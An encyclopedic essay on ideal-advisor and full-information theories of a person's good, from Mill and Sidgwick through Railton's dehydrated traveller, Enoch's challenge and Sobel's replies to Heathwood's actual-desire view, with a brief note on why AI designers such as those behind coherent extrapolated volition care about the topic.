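# Ideal-advisor theories of a person's good, and AI that serves a person's considered interests

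## What is an ideal-advisor theory of a person's good?

An ideal-advisor theory is a philosophical account of a person's good, meaning what makes a life go well for the person living it. On this theory, something is good for a person if a fully informed and clear-thinking version of that person would want it for the person as they actually are. The informed version is the ideal advisor, and the ordinary person, with their present knowledge, desires and limits, is the actual self. Sobel (2001), in *Explanation, Internalism, and Reasons for Action*, credits the name to the philosopher Connie Rosati, who used it in a 1995 paper criticizing such accounts.

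Ideal-advisor theories are a type of full-information account, which ties a person's good to what they would want if they knew all the relevant facts, including what each option would be like. Full-information accounts are a type of desire theory, on which a person's good depends on their own attitudes. Hedonists, by contrast, identify a person's good with pleasure, and objective-list theorists think that things such as knowledge and friendship benefit people whether or not they care about them.

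Heathwood (2014), in *Desire-Fulfillment Theory*, finds early statements of the desire theory in Plato's *Gorgias* and in Thomas Hobbes. In the *Gorgias*, Callicles recommends letting one's desires grow and satisfying them all, and Hobbes holds that each man calls good whatever he desires. The theory became influential only in the twentieth century, especially among economists. A. C. Pigou still thought that welfare consisted of states of consciousness, but he needed something measurable and could measure those states only indirectly, through money and desire. Later welfare economists dropped the states of consciousness and treated the satisfaction of preferences as welfare. Among philosophers the informed version became more popular, and Sobel (2009), in *Subjectivism and Idealization*, describes a broad convergence on it.

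Designers of AI systems are interested in these theories because an accurate model of a person's choices also predicts the person's mistakes, and a helpful machine should not act on those mistakes. In a comment on a forum post by Luke Muehlhauser and crazy88 (2013), the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky gave this as a motive for coherent extrapolated volition, a proposal that an AI act on what people would want if they knew more and thought longer.

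### From actual desires to informed desires

According to the simplest desire theory, a thing is good for a person if and only if the person desires it. Muehlhauser and crazy88 test this with the case of someone who wants to drink from a glass, believing that it holds water, when it actually holds bleach. Drinking would satisfy the desire but injure the drinker.

The case is less decisive than it looks, because the drinker wants what is in the glass only to quench thirst. A theory that counted only intrinsic desires, which are desires for things for their own sake, would already give the right answer. Heathwood's cherry pie example avoids this problem. Someone longs for a slice, unaware of having recently developed a severe allergy to cherries. The desire is intrinsic, so the restricted theory still counts it, but eating the pie would be a bad idea. The simple theory also misses things that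 would be good for people who don't desire them. Sobel supposes that he would love pineapple if he tasted it but has no desire for it now. The theory implies that pineapple could do him no good, which seems wrong.

Most desire theorists have responded by counting informed desires instead of actual ones, though it is disputed whether they are entitled to do so. In this second form, the theory says that a thing is good for a person if and only if the person would desire it if informed. *Full Information, Well-Being, and Reasonable Desires* (Shemmer 2011) explains what being informed has to include. The person needs information about the thing itself and its consequences. Theorists usually add information about the alternatives, since a person may be content with one option only because they have never heard of a better one, though Shemmer is unsure that this addition is needed. The person must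 also be able to understand the information. The theory then adds experience, because someone choosing between two films could read everything about both and still not know what effect each would have on them until they saw it. Finally, it adds instrumental rationality, the ability to fit means to ends, so that the new desires are properly based on the information and on the person's other desires.

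Some theorists require less information. Norlin (1995), reviewing Rosati's paper, points out that "full information" could mean everything there is to know about one's options or only as much as the person is capable of knowing. The weaker reading gives an informed-desire view that avoids some of the objections to full information. The classic versions of the theory still tend towards the stronger reading, because any omitted fact might have changed the person's mind.

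### The conditional fallacy

Suppose someone wants to go to the cinema tonight but does not know when the film starts. Looking up the time would be good for them. Their fully informed counterpart already knows the time and so has no desire to look it up. The second form of the theory therefore implies that looking up the time is not good for the actual person, which is plainly wrong.

A defender could reply that looking up the times is valuable only as a means to seeing the film, which the informed counterpart may well want to do. Sobel answers that the problem applies to information in general. People sometimes benefit from learning something for its own sake, but a fully informed self never wants to learn anything because it has nothing left to learn. The theory would therefore have to deny that learning is ever intrinsically good for anyone.

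This error is called the conditional fallacy, and the philosopher Robert Shope found it in a wide range of analyses in 1978. As Robertson (2003) explains in *Internalism, (Super)fragile Reasons, and the Conditional Fallacy*, it occurs when an analysis explains a claim P by a conditional of the form "if Q were true, R would be true", but making Q true interferes with P or with R. In the cinema case, P is the claim that looking up the times is good for this person, Q is that they are fully informed, and R is that they want to look up the times. Making Q true removes both the ignorance that made P true and the desire to look up the times. So the conditional is false although the claim it was supposed to explain is true.

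Idealizing can also create desires that have no bearing on the actual person's good. James Griffin, who defended an informed-desire theory in *Well-Being* (1986), recognized this. According to Heathwood, Griffin supposed that he might want caviar if he fully appreciated it, but said that giving it to him now, without first training his palate, would do him no favour. Sobel takes a similar case from Griffin, in which an informed self with a refined palate may prize an expensive wine that tastes to the actual self just like a cheap one. Shemmer gives the example of an uneducated labourer whose informed self has learned mathematics and discovered the joy of proving theorems. The informed self longs for a hard mathematical problem, but we learn very little from this longing about what would make the labourer's life go well.

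The third form of the theory removes the cause of these errors by changing the question to the informed self. Write A for the actual self and A+ for the fully informed and rational version. The three forms are then:

1. x is good for A if and only if A desires x.
2. x is good for A if and only if A+ desires x for A+.
3. x is good for A if and only if A+ wants A, in A's actual circumstances, to want or pursue x.

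The third form handles the earlier cases well. A+ doesn't need a cinema listing but knows that A does, and wants A to consult one. A+ enjoys the expensive wine but can see that A would be wasting money on it.

Railton (1986), in *Moral Realism*, gives a reason to ask A+ about A. A+ has all the information there is, so he presumably wants none for himself, but he might still want to want more knowledge if he were in the place of his less informed self. The third form therefore keeps the desires A+ has for himself from being counted as part of A's good. Railton admits that idealization may still affect A+'s wishes about A, because A+ may find it psychologically impossible to set aside his own desires entirely. He compares this to a measuring instrument that disturbs what it measures.

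### Copying the ideal self or asking it

The second and third forms correspond to two ways of using a better version of oneself. On the example model, the actual person copies what their ideal self would do. On the advice model, the actual person does what their ideal self would want them to do, given what they are actually like. Michael Smith drew this contrast for reasons for action, and Overton (1996), reviewing Smith, gives the argument for the advice model. A person's better self is calm in situations that make the person tense. The tense person may be unable to do what the calm self would do, so it would be foolish to take the calm self as a model. It is better to ask what to do given that one is tense.

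Smith, as Sobel quotes him, distinguishes two possible worlds, an evaluating world where the person is fully rational and an evaluated world where the person is in the circumstances in question, with whatever failings they have there. What it is desirable to do in the evaluated world depends on what the fully rational version of the person would want done there. Sobel thinks this improves on earlier theories, whatever one's view of ideal reasoning. He faults Sidgwick, Brandt and Bernard Williams for giving authority to what the idealized person is moved to do on their own behalf.

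The advice model may conflict with Williams's principle that a person has a reason to do something only if sound deliberation from their existing motives could lead them to decide to do it. Sobel argues that it does, because the model allows for what he calls "fragile reasons", which the actual self has and the informed self lacks. His example is a food with a singular taste that everyone who has tried it is glad to have tried, but nobody wants twice. An informed self who has tasted it would recommend it to an actual self who has not. Yet Sobel says that considering the taste itself would never move anyone, informed or not, to eat the food.

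Robertson answers that the actual self's reason to try the food is that it has a singular taste they have never experienced, not what the taste is like. They can know this and act on it before the first bite. Similarly, people go to libraries because they know there are things they don't know. The reply seems right about these examples, though it leaves open whether other examples would support Sobel better. It also gives Robertson a reason to doubt that an ideal advisor has to know everything, since an advisor could recognize that the actual self lacks some piece of information while lacking it too.

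Those who accept the advice model have not settled exactly which of A+'s wants determine A's good. Railton asks what A+ would want A to want. Sobel points out in a note that A+ might want A to have a desire only because it would unintentionally lead A to something else that benefits A. For example, an ambition that A will never fulfil might be worth having because of the friends A makes while pursuing it. If A's good is whatever A+ wants A to want, then A's good would include the ambition rather than the friendships. Sobel suggests asking instead what kind of life A+ wants A to have, and Heathwood similarly defines A's good as what the ideal self would want the actual self to get.

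### Versions from Mill to Griffin

Philosophers disagree about what idealization should change. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reasons for Action* lists several proposals for the corresponding theory of reasons, including full information, vivid awareness of the relevant contingencies, faultless deliberation and ideal virtue. If the ideal self is virtuous by definition, the theory needs an account of which traits are virtues before it can imply anything about value. Full-information accounts of a person's good try to avoid this requirement by idealizing only knowledge, reasoning and imagination.

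John Stuart Mill supplied an early model in *Utilitarianism* (1861). He held that the more desirable of two pleasures is the one preferred by all or almost all people who have experienced both, leaving aside any sense of moral obligation. Sobel takes the root idea to be that a person's preference between two options, formed in full acquaintance with both, settles which is better for that person. Mill, however, relies on a group of competent judges and applies their verdict to everybody, including people who might have preferred the other pleasure had they tried it. Later theorists kept the requirement of acquaintance but replaced the group with an informed version of the individual.

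In *The Methods of Ethics*, first published in 1874, Henry Sidgwick points out that a man's actual desires may not show what is good for him. Some kinds of conduct change what people want, so that they come to prefer a lesser good to a greater one, and a man who is never roused from this condition may live and die as a "contented pig" when he might have been something better. To meet this problem, Sidgwick says, we would have to define a man's future good on the whole as what he would now desire and seek if he accurately foresaw all the consequences of every course open to him and "adequately realised" them in imagination, which takes more than believing true statements about them. The informed judgment is one he would make in the present. Sobel calls Sidgwick's formula perhaps the first explicit statement of the full-information account. Sidgwick found the idea elaborate, and Heathwood notes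 that he did not in the end adopt a view of this kind.

John Rawls, in *A Theory of Justice* (1971), applied the idea to whole plans of life. On his view, a person's good is determined by the plan they would choose with what he called deliberative rationality. Knowing all the relevant facts, they would consider what living by each available plan would be like, and so discover which would best realize their "more fundamental desires". The person starts from desires they already have and works out how to serve them over a lifetime, so Rawls's version requires less transformation than one in which the person has lived through every option.

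In *A Theory of the Good and the Right* (1979), Richard Brandt described a procedure for testing desires one at a time, which he called cognitive psychotherapy. The person repeatedly and vividly brings the relevant available information to mind at the moments when it can affect a desire, and the desire is rational if it survives. A craving that arose from a false belief or an odd childhood association should fade. The procedure does not require omniscience, because the available information is limited to the science and public evidence of the person's own day. Brandt still looks to what the treated person would want rather than what that person would advise, so Sobel groups him with Sidgwick.

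The economist John Harsanyi started from a principle he called preference autonomy, which holds that a person's own wants and preferences are the ultimate criterion of what is good for them. He meant their rational wants, not every want they happen to express. In a 1982 definition quoted by Muehlhauser and crazy88, these are the preferences a person would have with all the relevant facts, the greatest possible care in reasoning, and "a state of mind most conducive to rational choice". The last condition is unusual, and it accounts for someone who knows the facts and can reason well but is too angry or frightened to choose sensibly.

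Griffin is harder to classify. Both of Sobel's papers list him among the defenders of the full-information account, and he takes informed desires to be those of someone who appreciates the nature of what they desire. But Shemmer cites Griffin for the view that desire is subordinate to value, so that it is reasonable to desire only what is already desirable or good. If that is right, appreciation lets a person see what makes a thing worth wanting, and they then desire it in response to its value. Griffin's caviar example also shows that he did not think people would always benefit from getting the objects of their perfected desires.

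### Railton's definition and the dehydrated traveller

Peter Railton published two statements of the theory in 1986. Later writers, Sobel and Shemmer among them, usually quote the one in *Facts and Values*. It runs to a single sentence, and each of its clauses adds a condition:

- An individual's good "consists in what he would want himself to want, or to pursue". The informed self's desires about the actual self's desires and pursuits are the ones that count.
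- The informed self forms them "were he to contemplate his present situation". The advice is for the person's real circumstances.
- He contemplates it "from a standpoint fully and vividly informed about himself and his circumstances". He knows the facts and can also picture them.
- And he is "entirely free of cognitive error or lapses of instrumental rationality". He draws no false conclusions and picks suitable means to his ends.

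*Moral Realism* is more explicit about the third condition. It gives A unlimited powers of thought and imagination, together with full knowledge of A's physical and psychological constitution, capacities, circumstances and history, and of the laws of nature that govern them.

None of the four conditions restricts what the informed self may want. Railton is defining non-moral goodness, and he sets moral and aesthetic value aside. He accepts that some people may be "put together" so that unappetizing things are essential to their flourishing. He would rather an objector call a cruel or philistine desire morally bad or aesthetically worthless than insist that what is desired could never be good for anyone. Self-sacrifice raises a related difficulty. A person with all the facts might want to give up something valuable for a stranger, but this would hardly be a sacrifice if it counted as part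 of the person's own good. Sobel says that defenders of the theory have usually counted only some informed desires towards well-being, and that it has proved difficult to say which.

The definition also omits goodwill. As Shemmer observes, John may want his neighbour to clean their common path more often, but this reveals John's goals rather than the neighbour's good. The advice model assumes that an informed self cares for the actual self in a way that John need not care for his neighbour. Adding that the advisor is benevolent would make the definition circular, as both Shemmer and Heathwood point out, because being benevolent towards someone means wanting what is good for them, and what is good for them is what the definition was supposed to explain.

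Railton's example is a traveller named Lonnie, who feels miserable in a foreign country. Lonnie wants to settle his stomach and craves something familiar, a tall glass of milk. But he is dehydrated, which is common among tourists and hard to notice in oneself. Milk is difficult to digest and would make him worse. Lonnie-Plus, the informed version of Lonnie, knows this. He also knows that Lonnie would find clear liquids distasteful, and how much so, but that they would help quickly and that feeling better would ease his homesickness. Taking everything into account, Lonnie-Plus would want to want clear liquids if he were in Lonnie's place. So clear liquids are good for Lonnie, although he desires milk.

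Another traveller, Tad, is in the same condition but happens to want clear liquids and drinks them. Tad perks up while Lonnie remains listless. Railton's explanation is that Tad's wants fitted his interests better. The fit may be pure luck, and what either man believes about his interests does not matter. Lonnie could be convinced that milk was the right choice and still feel no better. Railton takes this to show that a person's good can explain events, which is part of his case for treating value as real.

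Railton holds that Lonnie has an objective interest in clear liquids because of facts about his body, his tastes and his ability to acquire new ones, the effects of continued dehydration and the drinks available. Lonnie-Plus would want the liquids for Lonnie because he knows these facts, which Railton calls the want's reduction basis. The want itself does not make it true that Lonnie has the interest. Railton compares this to radioactive decay. If a perfectly informed physicist would assign a probability of one fifth to a certain rate of decay in a sample of uranium, the laws of physics and the condition of the sample fix that probability, and the physicist's judgment follows from it.

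A theory can use an ideal advisor constitutively, so that the advisor's verdict makes something good for a person, or epistemically, so that the verdict is only evidence of what is good. Sobel, who defends a desire theory, insists on the constitutive use. He holds that something is good for a person because they have the right sort of desire for it, and he doesn't count a theory as subjective if desires merely accompany the good. The sentence from *Facts and Values*, with its "consists in", also seems constitutive. But the passage about Lonnie suggests the epistemic use, and Sobel reads Railton as holding that the advisor's wants track a person's good without creating it. An epistemic theory can allow that the advisor is occasionally wrong, but if the verdict constitutes the good, the advisor cannot be wrong, so every implausible verdict counts against the theory itself.

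### Lewis and a comparison of the versions

David Lewis (1989), in *Dispositional Theories of Value*, starts from the schema that a thing of the right kind is a value just in case we would tend to value it under ideal conditions. The schema leaves open what valuing is, what conditions are ideal and who "we" are. Lewis takes valuing something to be desiring to desire it, which is close to Railton's "want himself to want". His ideal condition is the fullest possible imaginative acquaintance with the thing in question. On this view, to find out whether a quiet life in the country is a value, one would have to imagine it thoroughly, and knowing many facts about it would not be enough. By "we" Lewis means the speaker and others with similar dispositions, so his subject is value in general, and one person's good is at most a special case of it.

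| Version | Information | Reasoning | Experience | Whose desires count |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mill | Knowledge of both pleasures | No separate condition | Has had both pleasures | All or almost all competent judges |
| Sidgwick | All consequences of every open course | Accurate foresight | Consequences realized in imagination | The informed person, for themselves |
| Rawls | All relevant facts | Careful reflection on life plans | Reviews what each plan would be like | The person, through their more fundamental desires |
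| Brandt | Relevant available information | Repeated testing of desires | Vivid representation | The person after cognitive psychotherapy |
| Harsanyi | All relevant facts | Greatest possible care | No separate condition | The informed person, in a suitable state of mind |
| Griffin | The nature of the things desired | No separate condition | Full appreciation | The informed person |
| Railton | Full knowledge of self and circumstances | No cognitive or instrumental error | Vivid, with unlimited imagination | The informed self, about the actual self |
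| Lewis | Whatever acquaintance requires | No separate condition | Fullest imaginative acquaintance | "We", the speaker and similar people |

As the last column shows, the advisor was a late addition. Strictly speaking, only Railton's theory is an ideal-advisor theory, and the others are predecessors or closely related theories. Most versions require some vivid grasp of what the options would be like, at least in imagination. This requirement is much of the reason informed desires seem authoritative, and it is also the hardest to satisfy.

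### The ideal observer

Muehlhauser and crazy88 warn against confusing ideal-advisor theories with Roderick Firth's 1952 ideal-observer theory. Both follow a pattern that Norlin describes as familiar from accounts of colour, where a thing is yellow if it would look yellow to a certain kind of person under certain conditions. Firth used the pattern to explain moral judgments. On his theory, an act is right if an ideal observer would approve of it. This observer knows all the non-moral facts, imagines them vividly, and is disinterested, dispassionate and consistent, with no special tie to any of the people concerned.

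Norlin says that the natural judge for a theory of personal good is the person whose good is in question, supplied with better information. This judge is partial by design. Suppose that two people apply for the same job, which would suit either of them. Each applicant's ideal advisor wants that applicant to get it. The two verdicts do not contradict each other, because each concerns what is good for a different person. An ideal observer would have to consider both applicants together and approve or disapprove of giving the job to one of them. That approval would settle who ought to have the job, but the job would still have been good for the other applicant.

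## Why consult idealized desires instead of actual ones?

Desire theorists turned to informed desires because actual desires gave bad answers in cases like the glass of bleach. In *Why Idealize?* (2005), the philosopher David Enoch asked whether they were entitled to do so. He challenged all theories that make value depend on how people would respond under ideal conditions, including theories of a person's good. Subjectivists about a person's good hold that things are good for someone because that person wants or favours them. Enoch asked why they should ever prefer what a better-informed version of that person would want to what the person actually wants.

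### The watch

In a 2009 reply to Enoch, Sobel sets out the analogy at the centre of Enoch's argument. It makes sense to make a watch more reliable, by charging its battery or cleaning its mechanism, because the time does not depend on the watch. If the watch's reading determined the time, whatever it showed would be right, and a fresh battery could not make it more accurate.

On a subjectivist theory, my wanting something makes it good for me, so my wants can't be inaccurate about my good, and there seems to be no point in improving them. Improving them would make sense only if something was already good for me and better desires were a better guide to it. Subjectivists who idealize desires in order to track what is good therefore give up the claim that desire makes things good. If they keep that claim, the idealization is ad hoc, added to stop the theory from giving the wrong answers.

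Several other philosophers had made similar complaints, and Derek Parfit later agreed with Enoch, but Enoch's conclusion is the strongest. He thinks subjectivists have no reason to move from actual desires to idealized ones, let alone to choose one idealization over another.

Enoch's argument applies only to the constitutive use of an ideal advisor, on which Lonnie's good consists in what Lonnie-Plus wants. If Lonnie-Plus merely knows what is good for Lonnie, the use is epistemic, and Railton can explain each part of the idealization procedure as a way of reducing error. He can also check the advisor's verdict against other evidence, such as how people fare after following similar advice, and overrule it if that evidence is stronger. A theorist who uses the advisor constitutively can do none of this and needs some other reason to idealize.

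### Four possible reasons

Enoch considers four reasons for idealizing. The one he calls "natural" is that idealized desires track what is good more accurately, as an improved watch tracks the time more accurately. He thinks this is a good reason, but only for people who believe that value exists independently of desire.

A subjectivist might say instead that idealizing gets plausible results. Enoch grants this for the sake of argument but says it isn't enough. Many possible theories could give all the right answers, so a theory needs something else to recommend it. Sobel finds it surprising to suggest that desire theorists idealized to reach answers they had already chosen. Critics often complain that nobody can know much about what a fully informed person would want, and someone rigging a theory would surely have picked a more predictable procedure. This defence is only partial, because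 even if we have little idea what a fully informed person would want out of life, we know they wouldn't want to drink bleach, and cases like that led theorists to idealize.

David Lewis appealed to the way people ordinarily justify their choices. When we are unsure whether something would be good for us, we try to imagine it more fully, and we trust our desires more as we become better acquainted with the thing. We are especially willing to let desire decide in matters of taste, where trying the thing usually tells us all we need to know. Enoch replies that tracking explains this practice better. He thinks ordinary people are realists about value, perhaps without knowing it, and that they imagine their options carefully because they believe this helps them see which option is really better. Even if that belief is false, it is the reason they behave as they do, so the practice doesn't show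 that value consists in informed desire.

A revisionary subjectivist can accept all of this. On this account, people wrongly assume that value is independent of desire, and we should keep as much of the practice as we can without that assumption. We would still correct our beliefs and imagine our options, but we would come to understand "good for me" as what I would want after doing so. As a rough analogy, someone might think that being red is only a matter of how things look to people and still trust daylight more than a red lamp, because that is how we already use colour words.

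Enoch concedes that his arguments don't count against this fourth reason. He leaves open whether revisionary theories have other problems, but he concludes that only a revisionary theory is likely to be able to justify its idealization. Sobel observes that this weakens Enoch's attack considerably, since Lewis, Brandt, Williams and Railton all offered their theories in a revisionary spirit. Revisionists do have to admit that their theory departs from what people have meant by "good for me". Ordinary practice also doesn't settle how much imagining is enough, so it supports idealizing in general better than it supports any exact procedure.

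Joe Carlsmith's essay *On the limits of idealized values* traces the appeal of idealized subjectivism partly to a rejection of value as a brute feature of the world, and partly to the Humean thought that people can learn from the world how to achieve their ends but not which ends to have. Another motive is the hope of keeping what is valuable connected to what moves people to act. One of Carlsmith's own key aims is to explain how someone can ask what they should value and get the answer wrong. A theory that accepts every actual desire as it stands leaves little room for that mistake.

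### Wanting the thing as it is

Sobel offers a fifth reason, which he thinks most desire theorists had in mind all along. He imagines a woman who desperately wants to marry her high school sweetheart, not knowing that they are incompatible and that the marriage would fail. She does want to marry him in the ordinary sense, but she is attracted to the marriage she pictures, which she can't have. On Sobel's view, she wants the option as she falsely imagines it and not, in the sense that matters, the option as it is. Subjectivists think that whether someone benefits from getting a thing depends on whether they want it, so they have their own reason to ask whether the person really wants that thing. The obvious test is whether the person would still want it if they had accurate information about it.

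He compares this to a careful test of which ice cream someone likes best. The testers might cleanse the person's palate between flavours, make sure the person is equally hungry for each, and vary the order in case a lingering taste of toothpaste spoils the first one. They might also run the test double-blind, so that nobody steers it towards a favoured answer. These precautions help the person find out what each flavour tastes like, without assuming that one was their true favourite before they tasted it. In the same way, an informed person has a clearer view of what an option would be like, and their desire can still settle whether it is good for them.

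Enoch also argued that subjectivists start out committed to actual desires and need a special reason to depart from them, because the ideas that make subjectivism attractive, such as Railton's idea that a person's good must suit or engage that person, are about people as they are now. If actual desires gave the right results, Enoch says, no subjectivist would idealize. His case depends heavily on this argument, because he accepts that if subjectivism were neutral between actual and informed desires, better results would be reason enough to choose the informed ones. Sobel replies that people don't usually feel estranged from the desires they would have if they knew more. Visitors to a town ask the locals where to eat, and it would be very odd for them to refuse to ask because the desires they formed after hearing the answer would be alien to them. Counting all actual desires would also mean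 counting the ones the person disowns.

An anonymous referee pointed out a weakness in the ice-cream example. The taster wanted an enjoyable flavour from the start, and the test only identifies a means to that end, so the example doesn't show that information should be able to change a person's ends. Sobel answers that Enoch can't use this objection, because Enoch demands a justification even from Donald Hubin, who counts only actual intrinsic desires and uses information to find out how to satisfy them. This succeeds as a reply to Enoch, but it doesn't answer someone who agrees with Hubin, and Sobel allows that Hubin's approach may give results as good as idealizing does.

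### How much idealization does this justify?

Sobel's argument supports a stronger requirement than Williams's, which was only that the person have no false beliefs. Someone who wants to move to a town but knows only what the rent is may believe nothing false about it. But they are responding to a very incomplete picture of the town, and learning more could change their mind. Likewise, someone who has never tasted pineapple and doesn't want any is responding to a guess about what it is like. So the argument requires an accurate understanding of each option, including how it would feel, but not knowledge of everything. As Sobel notes, Lewis required completely accurate powers of imagination but not knowledge of every truth, presumably because many truths make no difference to one's sense of what an option would be like.

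It is less clear which facts count as part of an option. Someone who vividly and accurately pictures what happens to food in the stomach may lose their appetite for a good dinner. Counting only what an option is like to experience would exclude digestion, but it would also exclude facts that people care about and may never experience, such as whether an apparently faithful spouse is faithful. Sobel wants an understanding that is "phenomenological and otherwise", which includes both the spouse's conduct and digestion. His argument explains why accuracy matters, but it doesn't explain when a fact influences someone in the wrong way.

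Sobel's argument gives less support to other parts of the ideal advisor. It partly supports calm, which is a state of the person rather than information about the options, but can make their judgment more accurate, as a clean palate does for someone tasting ice cream. For example, calm helps when fear makes an operation look more dangerous than it is. But a person may know exactly what revenge would be like and want it only while angry, and the argument gives no reason to discount that desire. Harsanyi's requirement of a suitable state of mind therefore needs a separate defence. So does coherence, since someone can accurately imagine both a career at sea and a life at home with small children and want both. Empathy improves accuracy if it means being able to imagine how other people feel, because many options involve other people. If it means caring more about them, it adds a new motive,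 which accuracy doesn't require.

Sobel mentions another argument that would go further and justify full information directly. Hume thought that the role of reason is to discover what is true and false, and that desires can be neither. A desire formed with all the facts has therefore been influenced by reason as much as a desire can be, and trusting people's desires more when they are more rational doesn't seem ad hoc. Hallvard Lillehammer objects that the argument relies on normative notions, which makes it awkward for subjectivists who hoped to explain value without presupposing any. Sobel sets the argument aside because it doesn't fit what Williams and Lewis proposed. If they had wanted the most rational desires possible, they would have asked for more information than they did.

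### Idealizing differently, or not at all

Dorsey, a philosopher at the University of Kansas, thinks critics and defenders have both missed that idealization can play very different roles in a subjectivist theory. He agrees that subjectivism requires idealizing people's attitudes, but argues that most subjectivists do it the wrong way. He also ties a person's good to what they value, which is narrower than everything they want. A smoker may crave a cigarette without valuing smoking. One way to idealize the smoker's attitudes is to provide more information about cigarettes, and another is to find out whether the craving expresses anything the smoker values. A subjectivist could need the second without needing full information.

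Eden Lin goes further in his 2019 paper *Why Subjectivists about Welfare Needn't Idealize*. As Lin (2021) summarizes it in *Philosopher Spotlight*, subjectivists don't have to say that the attitudes that count are the ones people would have if they were fully informed, fully rational or otherwise idealized. Lin himself rejects nearly all existing subjectivist theories because of what they imply about the well-being of newborn infants, and he leans towards an objective-list theory. But he expects something like desire satisfaction to be on the list, so he still needs to know which desires matter.

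The most detailed defence of actual desires comes from Heathwood (2005), in *The Problem of Defective Desires*. His theory counts only intrinsic desires, which he also calls basic. Each satisfied desire adds its intensity to a person's welfare and each frustrated desire subtracts its intensity:

welfare = total intensity of satisfied desires − total intensity of frustrated desires

Suppose a thirsty walker wants to drink from a river, not knowing that it is polluted. To use invented numbers, suppose the desire to quench the thirst has an intensity of 5, and the illness would frustrate desires with a total intensity of 20. Drinking then gives 5 − 20 = −15, and going thirsty gives −5. The theory implies that the walker should not drink, without appealing to what an informed walker would want. Heathwood still thinks that quenching the thirst is good in itself. If we compare the two lives only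 up to a few minutes after the decision, before the illness starts, the walker who drank is better off. The same reply can be given for the cherry pie, where the allergic reaction outweighs the satisfaction of eating it.

Heathwood's other example is a patient who knows they need dental work but still wants to avoid the drilling. Information can't help, because the patient already has it. Counting the toothaches and uneaten meals that would follow from skipping the work still shows that the patient is better off having it done.

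The theory also requires a desire to last while its object is present, which Heathwood uses to explain disappointment. After a night of infomercials, someone may long for a vacuum device that cuts hair, then lose interest when it arrives. Sidgwick compared such things to fruit that turns to ashes in the mouth, and hoped that a perfect forecast would rule them out. Heathwood needs no forecast, because by the time the device arrives there is no desire left to satisfy. If the buyer remains delighted with it, the purchase was good in itself for the buyer, even if advertising created the desire.

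A person may love pineapple when they first try it, without having wanted it before. A theory of actual desires can count this benefit, though the case looks harder for it. Heathwood (2019), in *Which Desires Are Relevant to Well-Being?*, points out in a note about pizza that people form desires for particular tastes while they are eating. Someone who tries pineapple and loves it therefore wants that taste while they are having it.

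The 2019 paper adds a restriction. We can "want" something in the thin sense that we are disposed to pursue it, or in the fuller sense that it attracts us, and Heathwood counts only attraction. He describes a smoker who spends a month resisting almost constant cravings. Each day the smoker abstains, which is what he most wants in the thin sense, but the month is miserable. If he then dies of an unrelated aneurysm, he would have been better off smoking. An idealizing theorist can say that the smoker would not have wanted to abstain if he had known about the aneurysm. Heathwood instead says that abstaining never attracted him. Heathwood thinks idealized theories have their own problems, which make them untenable, and are perhaps never needed for the cases that motivate them.

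Heathwood doesn't entirely escape Enoch's challenge, however. Enoch asked Hubin why some actual desires should count and others not, and the same question applies to a theory that counts only attractions. Heathwood's main argument is that the restriction solves several problem cases, which is an appeal to results. His better answer is Railton's idea that a person's good must be something they could find attractive, which concerns attraction rather than dispositions to act. He also suspects that the simple theory of 2005 is false for a reason unrelated to information. In a case of Parfit's, someone meets a stranger on a train, hopes that the stranger will do well, and never hears of them again. The stranger's later success satisfies the desire, but it is hard to see how that success benefits the person who hoped for it.

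Oppression gives subjectivists another reason to idealize, since people may shrink their wants to fit what their circumstances allow. *Subjectivism without Idealization and Adaptive Preferences* (2020) argues that it is a mistake to erase or replace these adapted attitudes by appealing to ideal conditions, whether of autonomy or anything else. Heathwood's theory allows that someone would be better off with larger wants if they could satisfy them, but not that satisfying a small want does them less good than it seems to, if the want is as intense as any other. Jennifer Hawkins, in *Well-Being, Autonomy, and the Horizon Problem*, notes that theorists must sort flawed attitudes from sound ones, which is especially hard to do while giving the individual's own perspective the final authority. Separating informed attitudes from uninformed ones may not be enough, because a person who has adapted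 to a bad situation may understand it very well.

### What a helper may correct

The theories differ about when departing from a person's wishes still serves that person's good. Suppose a friend is trying to help the thirsty walker, a diner who has always refused pineapple, and the man in Rawls's example who wants only to count blades of grass.

If value is independent of desire, the friend may treat all these wishes as evidence and correct any of them. The grass-counter could know exactly what he is missing and still be wrong about his own good. On Sobel's argument, the friend can discount only wishes that rest on an inaccurate picture, such as the walker's wish to drink from the river and the diner's refusal. If the grass-counter has a full and accurate idea of the alternatives and still prefers the lawn, the friend has nothing to correct. On a revisionary subjectivist's view, the friend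 can correct whatever we would correct by thinking a decision over in our ordinary ways, and so can probably tell an angry person to sleep on it. On Dorsey's view the friend must idealize too, though supplying facts and samples would not by itself be the right way to do it.

Heathwood counts actual desires, and Lin thinks subjectivists may do the same. On this view, a person's basic desires are not idealized. The friend warns the walker because the illness would frustrate the walker's desires more than the water would satisfy them, and offers the diner a slice because the diner will probably enjoy it. The friend can still ask what an informed walker would want, but only as evidence of how things will turn out. The grass-counter goes on counting, and Heathwood thinks we would probably harm him by stopping him.

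Because the theory adds up satisfactions over a whole life, overriding a person's wish can still be good for them even when the wish is informed and intense, like the patient's wish to stay away from the dentist. Giving people new desires that are easy to satisfy can also be good for them, as long as the objects of those desires really attract them. Heathwood insists that a theory of welfare doesn't settle what anyone morally ought to do, so dragging the patient to the dentist could be good for the patient and still be wrong.

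## Could any advisor know what every possible life would be like?

Sobel's 2009 reply to Enoch depends on the ideal advisor having an accurate picture of each option, including how it would feel. He accepts that an idealization loses this justification to the extent that it can't supply such a picture. In *Full Information Accounts of Well-Being* (1994), he had argued that nobody could have one and called the full-information approach "unworkable". Connie Rosati and Don Loeb published similar criticisms in 1995. Ben Bramble, a philosopher who reviewed Sobel's 2016 collection *From Valuing to Value*, considers the objection that nobody could have such a picture the most serious one raised against subjectivism in the last thirty years. Even so, Sobel wrote in 2009 that informed-desire accounts were still the most plausible theories of well-being available.

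### Why the advisor has to compare lives

Someone's choice between becoming a nurse and becoming a sailor will affect where they live, whom they meet and what they come to enjoy. An advisor who knew only what a day on the ward and a day at sea were like could not tell which career would be better for them. The advisor needs to understand the lives that would follow from each choice and compare them, because a life that looks good on its own may be much worse than another that was available.

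Shemmer's formal statement of the theory requires the informed self to have information about all the possible lives available to the actual self, and to have experienced all of them. Even for one person there are a great many such lives, since a small choice early on can lead to very different ones.

It would be easier to give the advisor a detailed description of each life. The usual reason for thinking that descriptions leave something out is Frank Jackson's example of Mary, which L. A. Paul's *Becoming a Vampire* (2014) also uses. Mary has grown up in a black-and-white room and has read everything there is to read about colour. When she leaves and sees a red fire engine, she learns what it is like to see red. Philosophers disagree about whether she learns a new fact or gains an ability, such as imagining red things. Paul doesn't try to settle this, and an ideal-advisor theorist doesn't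 need to, because on either view an advisor who had only read about a life would lack something that the person living it would have.

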